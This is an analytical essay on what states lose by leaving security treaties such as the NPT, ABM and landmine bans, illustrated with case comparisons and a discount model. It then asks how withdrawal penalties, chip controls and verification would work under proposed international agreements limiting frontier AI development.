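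Allies' silence is also hard to interpret, because governments that depend on American protection have reason to keep their complaints private, and a joint statement contains only what all its signatories will accept. Distrust would be easier to see in what governments refuse to do. In October 2016 Russia suspended a nuclear research agreement with the United States and ended a deal on converting research reactors, and its Foreign Ministry declared that "we can no longer trust Washington" in such sensitive areas. But Russia gave American sanctions over Ukraine as its reason, so this episode is little evidence of the effect of the plutonium dispute.

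Germany's foreign minister said in 2020 that the American exit from the Open Skies Treaty was unjustified, yet in 2024 Germany accepted an American plan to station missiles on its soil. That does not prove the exit did no harm, because by then Russia had invaded Ukraine and Biden was president.

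## Comparing cases to separate the cost of leaving from other causes

Most states that suffered heavily around the time they left a treaty also did something else that angered other governments. Comparing states can help separate the two causes. If leaving in itself harms a state, states that left without otherwise angering other governments should have fared worse than similar states that stayed. States that tested a nuclear weapon after leaving should also have fared worse than states that tested one without leaving.

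### Sorting the states

The comparison needs a definition of punishable conduct that does not depend on how other governments reacted. Otherwise every state under sanctions would count as having done something punishable, and the argument would be circular. In the table, "other conduct" means a nuclear test, an invasion or annexation, or secret nuclear work.

| | Did not leave | Left or suspended |
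|---|---|---|
| **No such conduct** | Norway and most other treaty members | United States (ABM, INF, Open Skies); Russia in 2007 (CFE); Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland (landmines); Lithuania (cluster munitions) |
| **Test, invasion or secret nuclear work** | Iran (NPT); India and Pakistan (never joined the NPT) | North Korea (NPT); Russia in 2021 (Open Skies) and 2023 (CFE) |

No government is known to have imposed sanctions on any state in the top row for leaving a treaty. Every state in the bottom row has faced sanctions, whether or not it left a treaty. Conduct therefore explains who faced sanctions much better than leaving does. But the sanctions varied widely in severity and length, and comparing the states that never left shows why.

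### Iran, a member under sanctions

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and has never given notice of withdrawal. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). NIAC's *UN Snapback Sanctions on Iran Now in Effect, Risks of War Rising* lists six resolutions from 2006 to 2010.

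The 2015 nuclear deal suspended those measures. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran at first kept its commitments and later resumed prohibited work. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites.

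UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September 2025 through a mechanism called snapback (Davenport 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Any party to the 2015 deal could complain that Iran had broken it. The old resolutions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto could therefore block an extension of sanctions relief, but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany made the complaint, and only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions suspended.

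Iran had threatened to leave the NPT if UN sanctions were restored. One member of its parliament said that the parliament had a "finger on the trigger" and could approve the steps to leave within 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. Iran stayed in the treaty after the sanctions returned, and President Masoud Pezeshkian explained that foreign powers were looking for "a superficial pretext to set the region ablaze" (TRT World's *UN sanctions reinstated, but Iran stays put on NPT; IAEA inspections resume* (2025)).

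Staying in the treaty did not prevent a second war for Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. A memorandum formally ended the war in June, but in the autumn the American vice president, JD Vance, was still proposing talks on ending it. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that President Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal.

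At the end of 2026 Iran is still a member of the NPT, but it does not let the IAEA into the bombed sites. Before the 2025 strikes it had 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in an interview reported by Nuclear Engineering International that this would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, though he had no evidence that it intended to build one. In November 2026 the agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran probably keeps the material, and asked for access.

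On 23 November the Iranian Foreign Ministry said that Iran had not decided to leave the treaty. The secretary of Iran's national security council had said that the country might leave if the attacks resumed, Sputnik reported. Members of parliament have already registered the bills, according to *Fars* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta.

Iran thus faced sanctions and two wars without leaving, which is strong evidence against the idea that exit triggers punishment. Leaving could still harm Iran further. Kenneth Pollack, a Middle East specialist, thinks Iran will stay because it does not want to irritate Russia and China (Hussaini (2025), in *Iran won't risk Russia, China's ire by quitting nuclear treaty, expert says*). Both countries sided with Iran when the IAEA's board reported it to the Council again in September 2026. Russia also fuels Iran's power reactor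 at Bushehr, and the NPT forbids its members to supply nuclear fuel to other countries without inspections.

Iran has less reason to stay in the treaty because it has already been punished as a member. Its government feared in 2025 that leaving would give its enemies an excuse to attack, but they attacked in 2026 while it was still a member. Each penalty that other states impose on a member is one fewer they can threaten to impose if it leaves.

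### India and Pakistan, outside the treaty

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. Neither country had joined the NPT, so the tests did not violate it. The Security Council condemned the tests in Resolution 1172 and urged both countries to join, but it imposed no sanctions.

Individual governments imposed sanctions on Pakistan over its nuclear tests. American law required the president to end most aid, arms sales and government credit, and to oppose loans from international banks. Japan froze new loans. The United States began easing its measures within six months, partly so that Pakistan could borrow from the International Monetary Fund and avoid a default. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining sanctions over the tests on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, when he needed Pakistan's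 help in Afghanistan.

The American sanctions on India for testing lasted about 40 months, whereas the UN sanctions on North Korea have lasted more than 20 years. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology also exempted India from their rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear sites to inspection. India therefore gained much of the civilian trade that the NPT offers its members while keeping its weapons.

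The UN imposed sanctions on Iran, which has never tested a nuclear weapon, but not on India or Pakistan, which have each tested several. One explanation is that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty exposes a state to punishment. Iran had accepted inspectors, so the IAEA could document its failings and the agency's board could report them to the Security Council. India had made no such commitment. But India was a large democracy that Washington wanted as a partner, and the United States needed Pakistan's help, so the treaty cannot explain the whole difference.

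Leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could not get North Korea the same treatment as India, which had never signed it, because the UN Security Council ordered North Korea in 2006 to retract its withdrawal.

### The landmine and cluster-munition exits

The five European states that left the landmine ban offer the clearest test, because they left lawfully and had not invaded another country. Norway is a useful comparison because it also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but stayed in the treaty.

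Much of the criticism has come from charities and campaigners. Human Rights Watch warned in *Landmines* (2026) that new use, production and acquisition of mines were undermining the ban. MAG, a mine-clearing charity, saw "a difficult road ahead" in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). After Finland announced plans to buy mines, Overton (2026) warned of harm to civilians in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress*. Perttula (2026) reports in *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* that one organisation tried to stop the Finnish and Polish purchases by writing to the UN Secretary-General, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers.

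Human Rights Watch links the new use and production of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The five exits did not cause those casualties, because none took effect before 27 December 2025.

Finland expects to spend about €100 million on a million landmines, or about €100 each, to replace the more than a million it destroyed after joining the ban in 2012. Contracts should follow by the end of 2027 and production in 2028, according to Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, so the benefit of leaving is also delayed. With the annual discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a gain that begins two years after the exit is worth 81 per cent of an immediate one.

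Other European governments were never likely to impose economic penalties on the five states. All five belong to the EU, whose members cannot raise tariffs against one another, and none of the five depends on development aid.

The best-documented loss is in military cooperation. FOI's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a November 2026 study from the Swedish defence research agency, predicts that the return of mines will cause particular difficulty between Finland and Sweden. The two countries' forces work closely together, but Sweden remains in the mine ban treaty and interprets it strictly. The treaty forbids members to help anyone use mines, so Swedish engineers could not help a Finnish unit lay a minefield, and even carrying the mines or planning around them might be unlawful. The study concludes that the allies must quickly find ways to reconcile military needs with their legal duties.

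The remaining members' own treaty obligations create this difficulty for Finland, whether or not anyone wants to punish it. It should be manageable, since the United States never joined the ban and NATO has long planned operations that include both members bound by it and members that are not.

Allies have otherwise kept working with the states that left. On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs. By May, it had also announced that it would leave the landmine ban. Germany belongs to both conventions, yet that month it formally inaugurated the brigade it is stationing in Lithuania.

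If repeated exits damage a reputation more than a single one, as Helfer argues, Lithuania's reputation should suffer more than Estonia's or Latvia's. But those two never joined the cluster-munitions convention, so Lithuania's exit gave it the same freedom its neighbours already had. Partners who accepted Estonia's position had little reason to condemn Lithuania for adopting it.

Finland's diplomatic standing also seems largely intact. On 28 October 2026, nine days after news of the mine purchase, President Alexander Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister convened leaders from 29 countries to discuss control of the most advanced AI models. Norway, which had kept the landmine ban, still chose Finland as its partner. This fits Downs and Jones's view that a state has separate reputations in separate fields. However, the leaders may have attended because they cared about the subject, not because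 they trusted Finland.

Ukraine's position is legally weaker. A withdrawal from the landmine ban cannot take effect while the departing state is at war, so Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The wartime rule gave Russia's other neighbours a reason to leave before any attack.

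### Why strong and weak states paid differently

| State | Veto in the Security Council | Protectors | Economic position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Needs none | Others depend on its market | No sanctions |
| Five landmine states | No | NATO and EU | Inside the EU market | Criticism and friction with Sweden |
| India | No | None formal | Large market | National sanctions, lifted by 2001 |
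| North Korea | No | China, later Russia | Almost all trade with China | UN sanctions since 2006 |
| Iran | No | Partial support from Russia and China | Exposed to American sanctions | Sanctions and two wars as a member |

The United States and Russia can block any UN sanctions against themselves. Iran's case shows how much a veto matters even when another state holds it. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, when no veto could prevent it. A year later the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that observers see the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto new penalties. In 2006, when those two countries were willing to act, a referral led to sanctions within the year.

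China's veto power also helps explain why sanctions on North Korea came late. China opposed any action over North Korea's withdrawal but voted for sanctions after the 2006 nuclear test. The United States was largely preoccupied with Iraq in between, and its troops took Baghdad on the day the Council discussed the withdrawal.

Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them as well as the target, and the smaller economy usually suffers more. In a hypothetical case, an economy of 2,000 and an economy of 100 trade goods worth 20 a year. Ending that trade removes an amount equal to 1 per cent of the larger economy and 20 per cent of the smaller one. A government that imposed sanctions on the United States for leaving the ABM Treaty would have had the smaller economy.

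The United States can also act without the Council. Its secondary sanctions penalise foreign companies that do business with a target, so a bank or shipping firm has to choose between Iran and the American market. No other country could do the same to the United States. Hossein Shariatmadari, a hardline Iranian newspaper editor, called the returning UN sanctions "an empty shell" compared with the American ones, according to Iran International. He was arguing for a tougher Iranian response and had a motive to play down the UN measures.

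A state suffers less if it can replace the partners it loses. North Korea found a new source of income in Russia's war, and Iran can still trade with China. But a state that relies on one or two partners must keep them content, and Iran's dependence on Russia and China may restrain it more than the NPT does. An Iranian legislator who thought membership was no longer justified still called withdrawal a "very sensitive and complex" matter with political and economic consequences (Iran International's *Iranian MP questions staying in NPT after snapback sanctions*).

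The allies best placed to penalise Latvia or Finland rely on them to defend NATO's eastern border, so weakening either country would weaken the allies behind it. Those allies also accept much of the reason for leaving, since they fear the same Russian army.

Protection of this kind does not make a small state safe from every penalty. In December 2021 China blocked Lithuanian goods after Taiwan opened an office in Vilnius under its own name, even though Lithuania was in the EU and NATO. China cared enough about Taiwan to act, but it never joined the landmine ban. Neither did the United States, Russia or India, so several of the powers most able to punish Lithuania had no rights under that treaty to defend.

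Power also protects states that do more than leave a treaty. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, nine months after it left the ABM Treaty, and met no economic sanctions for the invasion either. The table's definition would allow moving its ABM exit to the bottom row, where it would be the only case without sanctions. However, Schmidt's finding on treaty cooperation after major-power exits suggests that neither a veto nor a large market prevents slower losses.

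### How far the comparison can go

The record fits the claim that leaving a security treaty lawfully does not by itself bring economic sanctions. But it contains few independent cases. The five landmine states acted together and gave the same reason, so they count as one decision. Add the three American exits, Russia's suspension in 2007 and Lithuania's exit from the cluster-munitions ban, and there are six. If each exit carried a probability p of sanctions, the chance of seeing none in n cases would be

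**(1 − p)ⁿ**

Six decisions to leave that drew no sanctions cannot rule out a sizeable risk of sanctions. If each decision had a 20 per cent chance of drawing sanctions, all six would pass without them about 26 per cent of the time. That figure falls to 5 per cent only when the chance per decision reaches about 39 per cent. The evidence is much weaker for states without a veto. Excluding the United States and Russia leaves only two decisions, both by EU members, and these rule out only a risk above about 78 per cent.

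The states that left are also unrepresentative because, as the earlier model implied, those that expected heavy penalties mostly stayed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leaving would cost ten states 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and that each would gain 3.5 from it. Only the first three would leave, so the observed average cost would be 2, compared with 5.5 for all ten.

Iran is a rare example of a state that considered leaving the NPT but stayed. Grossi said that after the 2025 war it could have left and become "a pariah state like North Korea". He heads the IAEA and has an interest in keeping Iran in the treaty, so he may overstate the danger, but Iranian leaders have acted as though they expected leaving to harm Iran seriously. The exits from the landmine treaty therefore do not show that a vulnerable state without allies could leave the NPT with as little harm.

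Comparison is difficult because states that leave treaties and governments that punish them often act for several reasons. FOI traces Finland's decision to political change in the United States and at home, to demographic and economic pressures, and above all to new assessments of Russian tactics in Ukraine. Any of these could also affect how allies treat Finland, regardless of its policy on mines. American sanctions on Iran began long before the nuclear dispute, and Bush lifted the sanctions on Pakistan because of Afghanistan, although Pakistan had kept its nuclear weapons.

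The two questions in the table are also not fully independent. North Korea probably left the NPT because it wanted a bomb, so its exit and its tests had a common cause. If Iran left without testing, its case could separate leaving from testing. The reaction to its exit would still be hard to interpret, because other governments would be judging a country that already has the uranium and no longer lets inspectors see it.

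## Whether leaving an AI agreement would cost more

No agreement between states yet limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build, so no state has left one. Any estimate of the cost of leaving has to start from the withdrawal terms that governments and researchers have drafted, and from the supply of the computer chips such an agreement would control.

### Withdrawal terms in one convention and several drafts

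The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 35, any party may leave at any time by notifying the organisation's Secretary General. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. A party does not have to cite extraordinary events or give any other reason for leaving.

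A government that left the Council of Europe's AI convention would lose very little. Members must report on their measures within two years of joining and periodically after that, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention provides for no international inspections or penalties. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not expressly regulate the economic aspects of AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). Leaving would free a government from some duties towards the people AI systems affect, but not from any limit on the systems' power, because the convention sets none.

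Researchers have drafted much stricter treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and took some of its principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is presented as an illustration by people who say they are not well versed in international law.

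Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the fullest terms on leaving in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs above 10²² would need approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building.

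A member could leave this agreement by citing "extraordinary events", as under the NPT, but it would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year, it would have to help the others certify that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. It would also have to either send its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, into custody approved by the coalition's leaders, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say that these duties go beyond anything they readily found in older treaties.

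Other states could also still take what the draft calls Protective Actions against the former member. Except in an emergency, they would first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They could then sabotage or seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the NPT. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents orderly withdrawal and sanctions as alternatives to the pre-emptive attacks that frightened states might otherwise launch.

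*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a shorter commitment. The agreement would cap computing power for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events.

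Finke derives the four months from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt one would take twelve. Members need to be free to respond before the outsider finishes building. Under the MIRI draft's 12 months, they might still be waiting when the data centre was finished.

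| Text | Duration | Notice | Reasons | Special duties on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | No fixed end | 3 to 4 months | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Unlimited | 12 months | Extraordinary events | Surrender or disable chips; remain exposed to Protective Actions |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, extendable by 2 | 4 months | Extraordinary events | None specified |

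Finke would omit the withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if no outsider could build frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was relatively successful. But that treaty let any party end it after a minimum term, with two years' notice and without stating reasons, and Japan did so. Omitting the clause also might not keep members in. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify leaving under the Vienna Convention.

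### Talks in late 2026

Governments are not yet negotiating terms like these. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). It brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

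Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding on military AI will work.

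An understanding of this kind needs no withdrawal clause. Either government could abandon it by changing its policy, and the other might not find out for some time.

### Chips as a penalty

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies design or make them. The governments that control those companies could stop deliveries to a state on the day it gave notice of withdrawal, and cloud providers could close its accounts as quickly. By contrast, after North Korea left the NPT, the Security Council took more than three years to sanction it. MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could restrain outsiders even if not every country had joined.

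A cut-off would stop new chips from arriving, but a departing state would still have the ones already in its data centres. A country with a large stock could keep training models, but its hardware would fall further behind each year. A country that rented its computing power abroad would lose access at once.

The United States has already carried out much of this threat against China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under licence, because it was building its own chip industry. He described that industry as "probably many years behind", although he had reason to say so as a member of the government that set the restrictions. A country that buys few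 American chips has little to fear from losing them, just as Iran, already under sanctions, had less to fear from leaving the NPT.

An agreement could restore the threat by first giving China something to lose. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might receive access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If Chinese hospitals and companies came to rely on American chips under the agreement, leaving would become expensive.

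The United States would be harder to penalise, because American companies design many of the leading chips. Taiwan makes most of them, but it depends on American protection and is unlikely to cut off the supply. China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, and in September 2026 Washington was still trying to get shipments back to normal levels. Although China imposed those controls in a trade war, they show that a rival can hurt the United States by restricting its supplies.

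Scher and colleagues describe three devices that would expose both countries:

- **Mutual kill switches.** Each government could permanently shut down the other's monitored chips.
- **Shared licences.** New chips would carry locks that need regular approval from several members, and the chips of a state that left would stop working when the others withheld it.
- **Hosting abroad.** Members would place key data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them after a withdrawal.

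Their own draft uses none of the three, and the first two would need further technical work and a great deal of trust. A government that held a kill switch could threaten to use it in a dispute over Taiwan or trade, and the chips it disabled might by then run banks and hospitals. A third country that hosted American data centres would probably hesitate to seize them.

Military threats add little deterrence against the strongest states. The draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent for Protective Actions, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Bombing data centres in Virginia or Guizhou would risk nuclear war, so the threat would mostly restrain countries that are already vulnerable to sanctions.

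### How fast rivals could respond

Russia took years to field new weapons after the American exits from the ABM and INF treaties. A rival could react much sooner to an exit from an AI agreement. Under the MIRI draft, members would keep their chips in monitored buildings to run existing models, so a government that decided to resume training would already have the hardware and electricity and could probably start within weeks.

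The remaining members would have to give notice themselves, which might slow their exit, but they could do so on the same day. If the United States gave 12 months' notice and China copied it within hours, both would be free of the agreement on almost the same date, a year later. Russia mirrored the American suspension of the INF Treaty just as quickly in 2019. A lawful exit would then give no head start, except to a state that had prepared better.

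Finke assumes that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. On that assumption, a mirrored exit would return both countries to a race that the United States had been winning. The United States would therefore have more reason to leave than China, unless the agreement had given China time to catch up.

### What inspectors would no longer see

Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would collect chip registers, declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and pass all of it to the United States and China. A state that left would lose this information immediately. Satellites and figures on power use would still reveal large data centres, but not whether the chips inside were running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to tell the difference.

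Small sites would be even harder to find, since sixteen chips would fit in an ordinary server room. Members would also lose the right to interview scientists who had worked on restricted research, which matters because better training methods can make a model more capable without more chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track if their governments cooperate. After an exit, a rival would have to rely on spies and defectors.

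A state that left the agreement would lose the right to request inspections of suspected sites. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but each inspection would need consensus in the agreement's Executive Council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Losing the registers and the continuous monitoring would matter more, because neither depends on a vote.

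Information about AI also goes out of date quickly. A six-month-old count of Russian warheads was still nearly right. But six months is most of the lead that Finke assumes the United States has over China, so a state could learn little about a rival's current models from old records of the rival's training runs. The lost information, L in the earlier model, is so probably worth more in an AI agreement than it was in New START.

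### Lost trust against an early gain

Other governments can take years to show their distrust. In Schmidt's data, the loss of cooperation was larger in the fourth year after an exit than in the first. A state leaving an AI agreement would hope to gain sooner, from an AI model that strengthened its economy or armed forces.

Finke assumes that members cannot shut down one another's chips. The great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, since a violation would have only minor material consequences for them. Finke adds that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, which is uncertain. A government that expected AI to do most of its country's work might care much less about how a violation would affect its next trade negotiation.

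### The exit model with a short horizon

These differences in timing matter most to a government that expects the race to be decided soon. In the earlier model, a state gains by leaving if its freedom is worth more each year than (1−d)S + dᵏ(qV + A). With the earlier values for the penalty S (10), the lost cooperation qV (5) and the rivals' reactions A (3), a discount factor d of 0.5 and a delay k of three years, the break-even gain is

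**0.5 × 10 + 0.5³ × (5 + 3) = 5 + 1 = 6**

The threshold changes little, falling from 6.8 when d is 0.9 to 6 when d is 0.5, but the penalty's part of it rises from 1 to 5. In the first three years, before lost trust and rivals' weapons have done any harm, a steady gain delivers 87.5 per cent of its total worth if d is 0.5 and only 27 per cent if d is 0.9.

The table changes one assumption at a time:

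| Assumption | Break-even gain, d = 0.9 | Break-even gain, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Values as before | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| No penalty | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Penalty arrives a year late | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Rivals react at once | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| Lost information is worth 2 a year | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Gain starts a year late | 7.6 | 12.0 |

Without a penalty, a government focused on the short term would leave for almost any advantage. This is close to the case Finke assumes, in which little besides reputation restrains the great powers. Reputation could keep governments in such an agreement only if they cared about the next decade, or if other members reacted to a departure within months.

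A penalty that arrives a year late raises the threshold for leaving less than two-thirds as much as an immediate one, and a government with a short horizon has good reason to expect a delay. Other states would have to agree on sanctions after the exit, both in the Security Council and under most national laws, while the leaving state pressed its allies to oppose them.

The last row of the table matters most for the drafts. When d is 0.5, each year of delay before the gain begins doubles the threshold, because the government values a gain half as much for each year it has to wait. A state that had to give up its chips before leaving could wait several years for its gain. A long notice period has a similar effect if suppliers stop deliveries as soon as a state gives notice. In that case, the MIRI draft's 12-month notice period would raise the threshold from 6 to 12, and Finke's four-month period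 would raise it to about 7.6.

### Penalties fixed in advance

Members would do best to set the penalty when they sign, while none of them knows who will want to leave. The penalty could be a deposit of money or chips that a departing member forfeits, much like the preset cost in Rosendorff and Milner's model of escape clauses.

The penalty should also take effect without a new decision, as snapback did when it restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025. Shared chip licences would also work without a new coalition or the risk of a veto. If every member had to renew the others' licences each month, a departing state's chips would stop working unless its partners chose to keep renewing its licences.

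A heavier penalty is not always better. States might refuse to join an agreement that they could not afford to leave. Those that did join might break it in secret, which Helfer gives as the usual alternative to open exit. Let C be the penalty for a state that other members catch cheating, and p the chance that they catch it. Leaving openly is the cheaper choice only if

**S < p × C**

If the penalty for leaving is 10 and the penalty for being caught cheating is 20, members must have a better than even chance of catching a cheat to make the expected penalty for cheating higher than the penalty for leaving. If the two penalties are equal, cheating has the lower expected penalty unless detection is certain. Cheating also brings the gain sooner, since a cheat does not have to wait out a notice period.

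The MIRI draft comes close to penalizing open withdrawal more than cheating. A state that follows its exit rules certainly loses its larger chip clusters, while a state that cheats loses them only if the others find out, though it runs a greater risk of sabotage or attack. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on detection through chip tracking, inspections, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Their exit terms are safe only if those measures work. If they work badly, milder terms would be better, because a state that leaves openly at least warns the others.

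Finke's five-year limit partly avoids this difficulty because members can wait for the agreement to expire instead of breaking it. But developers who expected it to lapse could use the final months to prepare for a burst of training, and companies could concentrate their lobbying on the renewal date.

### The case for a cheaper exit

The states most able to break an AI agreement are also the hardest to punish. The United States and China have Security Council vetoes and economies that other countries depend on, and both could keep building AI without foreign permission. A smaller country would be easier to punish, but it would be less likely to build frontier AI on its own.

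The gain from leaving an AI agreement could be much larger than anything an arms treaty denied its members. In about two decades after leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States deployed 44 interceptors. A government that thought a few months' lead in AI would decide its economic and military position for a generation would accept heavy losses to get it. An excuse would also be easy to find. The United States cited threats from third parties when it left the ABM Treaty, and a government leaving an AI agreement could nearly always call some new model abroad an extraordinary event.

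The model strongly supports this view if nobody fixed a penalty beforehand. A government with a short horizon would need a gain of only 1 a year, compared with 5.8 for one that planned further ahead.

### The case for a costlier exit

A head start has value only while rivals are behind. Suppose they matched the leaving state's new systems after one year, ending its gain. With d at 0.5, and the penalty of 10 and the lost cooperation as before, the gain would have to exceed about 11 a year, or about 35 a year if rivals caught up after three months. Neither calculation includes the harm that the rivals' own systems could do to the leaving state.

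Other governments would also have more reason to react than they had when the INF Treaty ended. A Tomahawk in Japan threatens targets in China, while Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If governments believed this, outsiders would join the remaining members in opposing the exit, contrary to what Schmidt found for ordinary treaties. Governments would probably have to believe it to sign such an agreement. A government that left while still believing it would also be risking its own population, so it would gain less by leaving or end up worse off.

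The penalty an AI agreement needs depends on how leaders see a race to superintelligence. If they think everybody would lose it, most will not want to leave, and the penalty matters only for those who change their minds. If they come to think one country can win, the penalty has to be immediate and large. An election could replace leaders who hold the first view with leaders who hold the second, much as a change of president led the United States to leave the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

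On present evidence, leaving existing AI agreements would do a country almost no harm. Leaving a strict agreement on the MIRI model would probably harm most countries more than leaving any of the older treaties, because chips come from so few places. It would harm the United States least, unless the country had accepted a switch or licence that others controlled.

### Evidence that would settle it

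China's own chips are the most useful thing to watch. If Chinese companies could train frontier models entirely on domestic hardware, cutting off American chips would barely penalise China, and S would fall close to zero. Steady purchases of licensed American chips would suggest that China still needs them. The small number of H200 orders in 2026 suggests that it needs them less, though China may have ordered few because it expected another restriction.

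Before signing an agreement, governments could measure how quickly a rival could respond to an exit. Data centre construction times are already public, at four to twelve months, but the time a company needs to switch existing chips from running models to training them is less well documented. If switching takes only weeks, an early exit would bring a much smaller advantage than its supporters expect.

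Trials of verification would show how much a state would lose by leaving an AI agreement and how likely it would be to get away with cheating. Scher and colleagues recommend pilot projects that use satellite images and other open sources to find and monitor data centres. If outsiders in such a trial could tell training from ordinary use without entering the building, a state that left would lose little useful information, and cheating would probably be caught. If they could not, leaving would mean losing valuable information, and cheating would probably go undetected.

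The exit terms that governments accept would be the best evidence of how far ahead they look. A government that expected to stay in an agreement for decades would lose little by accepting shared licences, because it would not expect to suffer the penalty for leaving. One that meant to leave when convenient would insist on short notice, no deposit and full control over its own chips. Trump and Xi next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. If their governments put the Shenzhen understanding into writing, its exit terms will be the first that the two leading AI powers have negotiated with each other.
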